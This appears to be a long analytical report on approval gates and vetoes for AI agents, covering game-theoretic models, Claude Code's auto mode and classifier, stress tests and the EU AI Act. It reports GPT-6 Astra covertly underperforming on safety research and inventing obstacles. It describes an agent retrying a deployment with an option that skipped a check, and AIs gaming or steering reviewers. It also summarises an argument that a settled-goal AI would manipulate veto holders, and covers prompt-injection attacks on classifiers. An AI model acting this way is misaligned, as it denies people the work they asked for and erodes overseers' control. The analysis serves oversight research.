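Designers could make an AI ask more often by making it less sure of what people want than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI less useful. In their simulations, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the AI had more actions to choose from. They point out that the person's answer is the AI's only source of information in the game. If the AI had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

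### Reasons not to ask

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) argues that even an uncertain AI with a rational overseer might not ask. One reason is that it may misunderstand the answer. Neth adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, booking at once brings 10 on average and asking 18. If Rob is more confident and thinks the range is −10 to 90, booking at once brings 40 and asking 40.5.

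The confident Rob has so little to gain from asking that Rob should stop if he mistakes a yes for a no, and a no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. The less confident Rob should keep asking until the error rate reaches about 31%.

Neth's other reason is that an AI may not value information at all. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that free information can't make a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Some people give extra weight to the worst case, and developers might want an AI that does the same. Such an agent can prefer not to learn something because the evidence might be misleading. In large problems, no computer can revise beliefs exactly, either. Neth argues that an AI that knows this should allow for the chance that it will revise its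 beliefs wrongly, and that any such chance means that in some situation it should reject free information.

These arguments show that an AI isn't guaranteed to ask, but not how often it would refuse to. The situations in which it would refuse may be rare, and an error rate of 1.2% matters only because Rob was already almost sure of the answer. Neth also assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems can sensibly be described as following decision rules of this kind, although nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to one.

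### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, but still assumes that the person and the AI want the same thing and interact only once, that the person is rational, and that asking takes no time or effort.

In one of their examples, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

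| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because the code is as likely to crash the computer as to work, and a crash would do more harm than working code would do good. A person with version 2.0 allows it, and the average outcome is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because the legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. An AI that shares a rational person's goals can therefore do best by sometimes bypassing that person's veto.

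If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person would refuse both bad combinations and the average would reach 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always asking is among the best policies. But in some of their games, letting the AI send one more message, even if it still can't pass on everything, changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the person more information can also make the AI ask less. If both sides play as well as possible, the average outcome doesn't fall in any of these cases. It can fall if the person ignores what the AI's decision to ask implies, and the AI could then have an incentive to keep the person less informed.

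*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a harm that both sides would want to prevent. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which makes the action worth −840 to the operator. The operator can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard and a 70% chance that the action is safe and worth 430. She therefore values the action at 49 on average and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack is likely to topple.

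The failure disappears if the operator understands a request as a warning, because she would then stop the robot. In Tong's example, the robot thinks there is only an even chance that the operator has these preferences, but an agreement to ask when there is a hazard would still raise the average outcome by 96. Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from accidents or from the robot's pattern of requests. The robot in this model can't withdraw its own proposal, so the problem looks worse than it would be for an agent that could abandon a dangerous plan.

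In both models, the person learns something from being asked because the AI doesn't ask about everything. If a prompt appears before every command, the person can't take its appearance as a warning and would have to learn about the danger from what the prompt displays.

### When asking has a cost

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the person send the AI a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The AI estimates the person's preferences from these choices and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. When messages are free, the results match those of the original game. An uncertain AI always does best to defer to a rational person, and an AI with no uncertainty never does best to defer to a person who makes mistakes.

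If sending messages reduces the payoff, an AI with no uncertainty should never defer, even to a perfectly rational person, because it would lose value without learning anything. An uncertain AI should defer only if the expected improvement exceeds the loss. For the confident Rob, any loss above 0.5 is too much. This loss is part of c, so a slow or expensive approval process gives a well-meaning AI a reason to avoid review.

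Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned a person's preferences from 30 error-prone choices. An AI that kept only its single best estimate of those preferences never deferred. They conclude that developers should use methods that track uncertainty, even approximately.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an AI and a person who interact repeatedly. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust it or check. The person can intervene only if the AI asks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if a change gives the AI more freedom and leaves the AI better off, it can't make the person worse off. The main condition is that whenever either side changes its own behaviour, its gain or loss matches the change in a single shared quantity. Asking must also carry a suitable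 burden.

They also consider an AI and a person who receive the same reward, which penalizes unsafe actions and review. If the two follow the safe pair of policies that needs the least review, neither can do better by switching to another safe policy. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, an AI learned to ask a simulated person when it came near the lava. It avoided the lava completely, although the person only picked safe moves at random. The approach also reduced safety violations when two language models played the AI and the person in tasks with digital tools.

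These guarantees are for designers who can shape both the AI's rewards and the person's. Overman and Bayati present their conditions as specifications to build into a system, and don't assume they hold naturally. If the AI has learned goals that its designers didn't intend, its gains may not be linked to the person's.

### Controlling the agenda

In all of these models, the AI decides whether to ask. At an enforced approval prompt like Claude Code's, the AI can't simply skip the review, but it still decides what to propose.

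Suppose the AI has four options, worth 10, 4, 0.1 and −5 to the person. It prefers them in the opposite order but would rather carry out any of them than do nothing, perhaps because its training rewarded finished tasks. The AI expects a perfect reviewer to refuse the option worth −5, so it proposes the one worth 0.1. The reviewer allows it because it is better for the person than doing nothing. The person therefore gets a hundredth of the value of the best option, even though the reviewer made no mistake.

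Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed this kind of power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official proposes a level of public spending, and voters can only accept it or fall back on a fixed alternative. Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 100, the fallback is 60, and the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The voter will accept anything up to 140, so an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes 140, or slightly less. A worse fallback lets the official get a larger budget: if it were 20, the official could get 180.

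The same is true of a veto over an AI. If doing nothing is worth −6 to the person, for example because a server is about to fail, the AI could get approval for the option worth −5. A perfect veto guarantees that the person does at least as well as the status quo, but it doesn't guarantee them any share of what the AI could have achieved.

An AI with interests exactly opposite to the person's would value each option at minus its value to them, so it would rather do nothing than something worth 0.1 to them. It would leave the status quo in place against a perfect reviewer. Against the strong reviewer it would propose the option worth −5, which would get through one time in ten and leave the person with an average of −0.5. With the weak reviewer the average would be −4.25. The veto therefore guarantees the person at least the status quo only if the reviewer doesn't miss harmful proposals.

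Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a manager who must rely on a better-informed employee is usually worse off keeping a veto than handing over the decision completely, unless their interests conflict sharply. An employee who fears a refusal adjusts proposals to make them acceptable, so the proposals reflect less of what the employee knows. A rational reviewer's veto could never lower the average outcome if proposals were fixed, but here it can, because it changes what the employee proposes.

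The manager can do much better by choosing what happens after a refusal. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2008) proves that a veto with the right fallback can achieve whatever any other arrangement could, as long as the manager can't use payments to influence the employee. In the example with four options, suppose the person could get a value of 3 by having the work done another way. They would refuse the option worth 0.1, so the AI would have to propose the one worth 4. A good alternative can therefore help the person even if they never use it. But a reviewer at an approval prompt seldom has such an alternative ready, and having one changes what the AI proposes only if the AI expects the reviewer to use it.

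### Selection for approval

An AI can exploit a reviewer's mistakes even without opposing goals, if its actions are selected according to whether reviewers approve them. Developers often train a model on people's judgements of its work, and this training rewards a harmful action that a reviewer wrongly approves as much as it rewards a good one.

Suppose a developer trains the AI in the running example to repeat the kinds of action that the strong reviewer approved. About one in 1,000 of those actions is harmful, so the AI's harm rate would fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

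However, if the reviewer consistently misses the same kinds of harm, the remaining harmful actions are all of a kind that the reviewer approves. The detection rate for the AI's actual proposals is then 0%, although it would still be 90% in a test with ordinary harmful actions. Combining that 90% with the new harm rate gives an estimate of about one harmful action run per 10,000 proposals, when the true figure is about one per 1,000. If the misses were random, so that the reviewer would usually catch the same action on another day, the detection rate would stay at 90% and the estimate would be right.

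An AI that can choose among several versions of an action can have the same effect without further training. Suppose each of ten versions of a harmful action has an independent 10% chance of getting past the strong reviewer. The chance that at least one would get through is 65%. If the AI could predict which version would get through and proposed it, the detection rate would fall from 90% to 35% and the expected value from 0.885 to about 0.33.

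Garber and colleagues cite research by Lang and others (2024) in which training on human feedback could lead an AI to present work that looked good but had hidden flaws, because the people judging the work saw only part of what the AI had done. A detection rate measured on ordinary actions therefore probably overstates how well reviewers protect against an AI that has learned from their approval. Testing reviewers on harmful actions proposed by this AI would give a better estimate, but someone would first have to recognize those actions as harmful.

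### Work that a veto can't compel

A veto also doesn't let the reviewer make the AI work well. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its researchers had noticed the model GPT-6 Astra adding unnecessary requirements to safety research tasks, giving up on solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

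To test this, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

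Open refusals explained little of the gap. It was still 5 percentage points without them, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed the cases in which the model decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. thezvi's newsletter article *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes the report at length, adds that an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of the original incidents as misalignment.

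A reviewer at an approval prompt would have had little to block, because poor work can consist entirely of harmless actions. In the running example, poor work lowers g, the value of a good action, but doesn't change p. If g fell in proportion to the number of completed items, it would drop from 1 to 0.625. The expected value would then fall from 0.885 to 0.52 with the strong reviewer and from 0.11 to −0.25 with the weak one, even though their error rates stayed the same. Refusing an unsatisfactory result leaves the work undone, and the same model makes the next attempt.

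OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation for Astra's behavior. Many of the tasks involved activities that look dangerous out of context, such as training models to evade monitoring. The evidence doesn't suggest that Astra was trying to escape oversight, and OpenAI found no sign in the model's reasoning of a plan to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of requests for safety work and 0.11% of requests for capabilities work. The true rates may be higher, since the model didn't always write such decisions down.

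The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for work that scores well. IT之家 reports that OpenAI tested one of the automated graders from this stage and found that it scored quiet withholding higher than either an open refusal or a complete answer. This resembles selection for approval, but OpenAI couldn't establish that the grader caused the gap.

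### An AI with a settled goal

The models in which an AI welcomes a veto all assume that the AI expects to learn from it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an AI that doesn't. Clark calls a goal "settled" when the AI gives human intervention no credit for correcting either the goal or the AI's mistakes in pursuing it. A veto can then only hinder the AI, so anything that makes people less likely to use it helps the AI reach its goal, whatever the goal is.

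An AI that is trying to help and is unsure how has more reason to ask a reviewer who makes fewer mistakes, but an AI with a settled goal can have more reason to avoid that reviewer. Suppose an AI with a settled goal assigns a value of 1 to an action that harms people. If a weak reviewer would reduce the value it expects by 0.15 and a strong one would reduce it by 0.9, the AI has more to gain by avoiding the strong reviewer.

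Clark argues that an AI with a benevolent goal would have no reason to destroy people, but could still have a reason to influence the few who hold the veto so that they never used it. Under Clark's assumptions, the harm to those few would count for little in a goal that added up everyone's welfare. If neutralizing the veto let the AI achieve an extra 1% of its goal, at least 1% of the population would have to hold the veto before the harm to them outweighed the gain. Fifty reviewers in a population of a million would be only 0.005%, so the harm to them would not outweigh it.

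That comparison requires the AI to add up individual welfare and count only the harm to the reviewers. It also treats the most the goal could achieve as equal to the population's total welfare, which Clark acknowledges is a stipulation. An AI that cared about the wider effects of humans losing control would have more to weigh against the gain.

The broader argument has exceptions too. It doesn't apply if the AI is uncertain about its goal, or is sure of the goal but expects people to catch its errors. Nor does it apply to an AI without a complete ranking of outcomes, which some researchers have proposed building so that it won't resist being shut down. Even an AI with a settled goal will leave the veto alone if interfering with it would do its goal more harm than good. Clark accepts that the argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its size, and that researchers disagree about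 how common settled goals are in real systems.

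## How approval gates are used in deployed AI systems

Claude Code's original default required a person to approve every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, so a programmer couldn't start a large task and walk away. Programmers who disliked the prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do but needs configuring for each new capability. They could also use `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off the prompts without adding another safeguard.

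In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code as a preview for Team plan customers. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is now available to every Claude Code user, including those using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Users can still choose Manual mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organization.

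### The path of an action through auto mode

Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a bug and deploy the corrected program. The agent reads the code without review, because reading changes nothing. It also edits project files without review, because the programmer can inspect the edits later and undo them with version control. The commands to run the tests and deploy the program both go to the classifier. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode is meant to block that second attempt, because it could affect shared systems.

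| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Matches a user's "deny" rule | Claude Code blocks it |
| Matches a user's "ask" rule | A person decides |
| Reads files, searches text or navigates code | Runs |
| Matches a narrow "allow" rule, such as running a code formatter | Runs |
| Edits ordinary files inside the project | Runs |
| Runs other shell commands, fetches web pages, uses outside tools, starts another agent or changes files elsewhere | The classifier decides |

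Deny rules in Claude Code apply even in the mode that skips all prompts, but allow rules can be suspended. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any allow rule broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that lets every Python script run, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Project files can be edited freely except for those in the protected paths listed in Anthropic's documentation, which include the folder where version control keeps its history. Edits to these paths never run automatically unless the user has bypassed permission checks. An agent that damaged the version control folder could make its other edits impossible to undo.

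The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed the results of earlier commands because they might contain an attacker's instructions. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it also received this material, whereas Hossain and colleagues found that human volunteers judged requests better when they could see the log.

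The classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of branches on a shared server, and the question "can we fix this?" doesn't authorize a fix. By default, the classifier trusts only the project's own repository, so an organization has to list its other trusted servers and services.

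After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer path. A person usually gets involved only if an ask rule applies, the agent decides to ask, or the agent is blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session. If there is no user interface, Claude Code ends the session at either limit. The classifier is designed never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks it to. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

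### What people do when the agent asks

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The figure is weak evidence for that, because any sensible reviewer approves nearly everything when harm is rare. In the running example, the weak reviewer approves 96.9% of actions, slightly less than the strong reviewer (98.6%) and a perfect reviewer (99%). The low detection rate among Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence of inattention.

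People would also reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with equal care, because rejecting a plan is often a way to steer the work. A programmer may reject a harmless plan because another approach would be better, and the agent can then revise it. Refusing a command at an ordinary approval prompt is a poor way to give that kind of direction.

Settings files give clearer evidence that people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules let any Python or JavaScript program run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, a reviewer who catches 15% of the harmful actions they see would, with these bypasses, stop only about 11%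 of all harmful actions.

People still manually review some actions that are hard to undo. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article based on customer interviews, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each command by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. At the self-driving company Nuro, an engineer uses auto mode for all his own code but reads every comment on a colleague's work before the agent posts it. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

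*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 69.2% of survey respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files. Participants considered both the type of action and how easily they could reverse it. Their scrutiny ranged from careful review to blanket approval, and some became more willing to grant permission as they gained experience with a particular agent.

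Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts include a block by the classifier. The company regards this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the blocks could equally be mistakes. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of good actions, a session in which it reviews 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. To tell whether the blocks were correct, Gusto would have to check whether the blocked actions were harmful.

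### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

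This comparison is observational, because users chose their own mode. If people switch to manual review when they work on live infrastructure, as the Gusto engineer does, the manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious damage. They could then have a higher rate of harm even if manual review is safer for any given task.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, and 63 in each group contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions or the share of each kind that its systems flagged.

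The model that graded the sessions may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier. If both tend to mistake a vague request for permission, the grader would miss some of the harm that auto mode lets through. Auto mode could also look worse than it is because its sessions probably run longer, which gives each one more chances for something to go wrong. The comparison is consistent with the tester experiment, but it can't show how much of the gap the classifier caused. Randomly assigning new sessions to the two modes would show that.

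### A stress test on ambiguous requests

An independent test of auto mode found far more misses than Anthropic had. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine work on servers and deployments. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which target the user meant, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's response to each with a correct answer they had set in advance.

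| | Harmful actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | 17% | 0.4% |
| Stress test, actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Stress test, all actions | 81.0% | not given |

Edits to project files, which never reach the classifier, made up 36.8% of the actions. This gap was widest in cleanup tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have stopped. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a state file, a record that other software relies on. Version control can restore such a file, but it can't reverse what other software did after reading it. Leaving edits unreviewed is therefore reasonable only if the damage stays inside the file.

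Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 29.7% of those it should have stopped and 31.9% of those it should have allowed, about the same as blocking three in ten at random. At those rates, the running example does slightly worse than it would with no reviewer.

Differences between the test sets explain much of this. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 actions that employees had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harmful actions nobody noticed. Its 0.4% comes from ordinary work, in which most actions are easy to judge. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests that left the limits of the user's permission unclear, and most of the misses Anthropic examined also involved mistakes about permission. Ji and colleagues describe their workload as fundamentally different and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

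The share of an agent's harmful actions that auto mode misses depends on how many of them come from ambiguous requests. If auto mode misses 81% of those and 17% of the rest, it would miss 23% overall when a tenth come from ambiguous requests, and 49% when half do. A programmer can lower the proportion by naming the exact branch or server in the request.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since the April 2026 stress test. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, spent two weeks attacking it and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project, such as whether a repository is public. Across the attacks Apollo shared and a second set it kept secret, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the improvement may not carry over to an agent that misreads a vague request.

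### Gates from other developers

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In every scenario, a web page or other outside content contained hidden instructions to do something harmful, such as leaking data. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no review, so the success rate was about 69% lower with Auto-review.

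None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed, so the classifier had almost nothing left to prevent. The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's products in this test comes mainly from the models, not the gates. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

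OpenAI designed Operator, its web-browsing agent, with three levels of control. It asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks altogether. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can ask the user for a simple confirmation or hand control back to the user, who may change the details of an action before it runs. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each action.

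According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, GitHub's coding agent can save work to a separate branch but can't push changes directly to the main version of the project. A person can then review the finished work once instead of approving each step. This works for code because the separate branch keeps the changes from taking effect, but it wouldn't work for an agent that sends emails.

Outside software, European law sets a stricter gate for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a list of wanted people. Under the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so either person can block action. Because both look at the same pair of faces, they may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second check adds less protection. EU or national law may exempt policing, migration, border control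 and asylum from the rule where a second check is considered disproportionate.

### When an agent should escalate

An agent that can decide for itself when to involve a person needs a rule for doing so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive one from two costs. Escalating a decision to a person costs a fixed amount of labour. Acting alone costs nothing if the agent is right and a larger amount if it is wrong. If the agent has a probability q of being right, acting alone costs (1 − q) × error cost on average, so it should escalate when

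q < 1 − (labour cost / error cost).

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, an agent should act without asking only when it is more than 75% sure. If asking counts as a loss of 1, an agent that is 80% sure should act, because its expected loss from a mistake is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. An agent that is 70% sure should ask, because its expected loss from acting is 1.2. In the running example, where the loss is 100 for a mistake and 0.05 for a 30-second review, the threshold rises to 99.95%.

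The rule assumes that the person always gives the right answer. With the weak reviewer, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 0.53%, not 0.05%. An agent that followed the original rule would send the reviewer many actions that it should have run without asking. Escalation in this model also gives the person more than a veto, since they make the correct decision themselves instead of only refusing a wrong one.

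A second assumption is that the agent estimates its chance of being right accurately. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. If an agent acts alone whenever its confidence is above 75%, and it is overconfident by ten percentage points, it acts alone whenever its true chance of being right is above 65%.

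The models also had very different thresholds for acting without escalating. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when its accuracy was about 53%, while for the smaller GPT-5-nano that point was 91%. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. Telling the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating helped most when they could also reason at length. With both the instruction and the longer reasoning, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about whether to escalate rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

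Training worked even better, with one small model learning to calculate the expected cost step by step and then making the right choice almost every time, including on a kind of decision it hadn't seen in training. But each question included the prediction's likely accuracy. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. A coding agent about to delete a folder rarely has such an estimate. A threshold of 99.95% is also very hard to check, because an organization would need thousands of decisions with known answers to tell a 0.05% error rate from a 0.5% one.

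### How much to leave unreviewed

Other rules set the share of actions to review, without judging each one separately. Reviewing only some actions can be best when errors spread, as in the second cost model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions introduce an error, and each error then loses 0.2 per action until a reviewer next looks at the work and corrects it. The agent might have misread the format of a date, for example, and entered every later record wrongly. A review costs 0.05, and the organization reviews a randomly chosen share s of actions. On average, an error that escapes immediate review lasts for 1/s actions, so the total cost per action is

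0.05s + 0.01 × 0.2 × (1 − s)/s.

| Share reviewed | Cost of reviews | Loss from errors | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| 100% | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

The best policy is to review one action in five. The best share to review is the square root of the expected loss per action from a new error (here 0.002) divided by the cost of a review, as long as the result is below 1. Reviewing four times as often would be worthwhile only if errors did 16 times as much damage.

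The calculation's result depends on how often the reviewer catches errors. If each review catches an error only 15% of the time, the best share rises from 20% to 52%, and even then the total cost is 0.05, nearly three times as high. The calculation also treats c as constant, although reviewers may tire, as they do in Turan's simulation. Most importantly, it assumes that a later review can correct earlier work. That is true of a wrongly entered date, but not of a payment or an email that has already been sent. The reviewer has to check those actions before they run, and random checks would let most of them through.

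### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and a person doesn't have to approve every action. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The next table compares the article's main requirements with what a one-sided veto provides.

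| What Article 14 asks for | What a veto provides |
|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Nothing, unless the prompt and training supply the information |
| Overseers stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | Nothing, and frequent prompts may encourage that tendency |
| Overseers can decide not to use the system or its output | Yes, if they can refuse before the output takes effect |
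| Overseers can override or reverse the output | Refusal only, with no substitute decision and no reversal afterwards |
| Overseers can interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | It stops the next action, but not one already running, and the resulting state may not be safe |
| Two people separately confirm a remote biometric identification | Only if each of them can block |

The law lists the powers to "disregard, override or reverse the output" as alternatives, and requires oversight measures "as appropriate and proportionate". A company might therefore argue that a veto is enough where every consequential action waits for approval. That argument would be weaker for a system that acts immediately, because its output has an effect before anyone can disregard it. A veto also doesn't guarantee a safe halt, as Waymo's stalled cars showed in San Francisco.

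A classifier alone wouldn't satisfy Article 14 either, since the article requires oversight by "natural persons". This requirement probably doesn't affect most uses of Claude Code. Nannini and colleagues place ordinary coding agents under the act's transparency rules, but they put agents that screen job applicants in the high-risk category. A recruiter with a veto over such an agent's rejection emails could stop an unfair rejection, but would have nothing to veto if the agent ranked a good candidate so low that it never proposed an interview.

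Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, companies and authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

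### Matching oversight to reversibility

A report on AI agents recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It accompanies a non-binding international consensus on AI safety priorities, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries reached after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Approval prompts are one of several methods the report describes, along with live monitoring, reviewing actions in batches and using AI to help the overseer. The Singapore government's framework for agents similarly calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

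A veto suits the part of this advice about irreversible actions, since it applies before they run. Auto mode follows the same principle when it leaves ordinary file edits to version control. But the companion report treats the ability to interrupt an agent as a separate requirement, which includes pausing, redirecting and stopping the agent and reversing its actions. A veto provides only part of that. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo each group as a unit, which would provide some of the rest.

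The companion report also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The break-even condition supports this, because the same reviewer does less good as harm becomes rarer. However, to be 95% confident that an agent's harm rate is below 0.1%, an organization would need to observe about 3,000 actions in a row without a harmful one, and be sure that it would have noticed any harm. Those actions would also need to include the kinds that the agent will take without approval, since 3,000 harmless file edits are weak evidence that it can be trusted to send payments.
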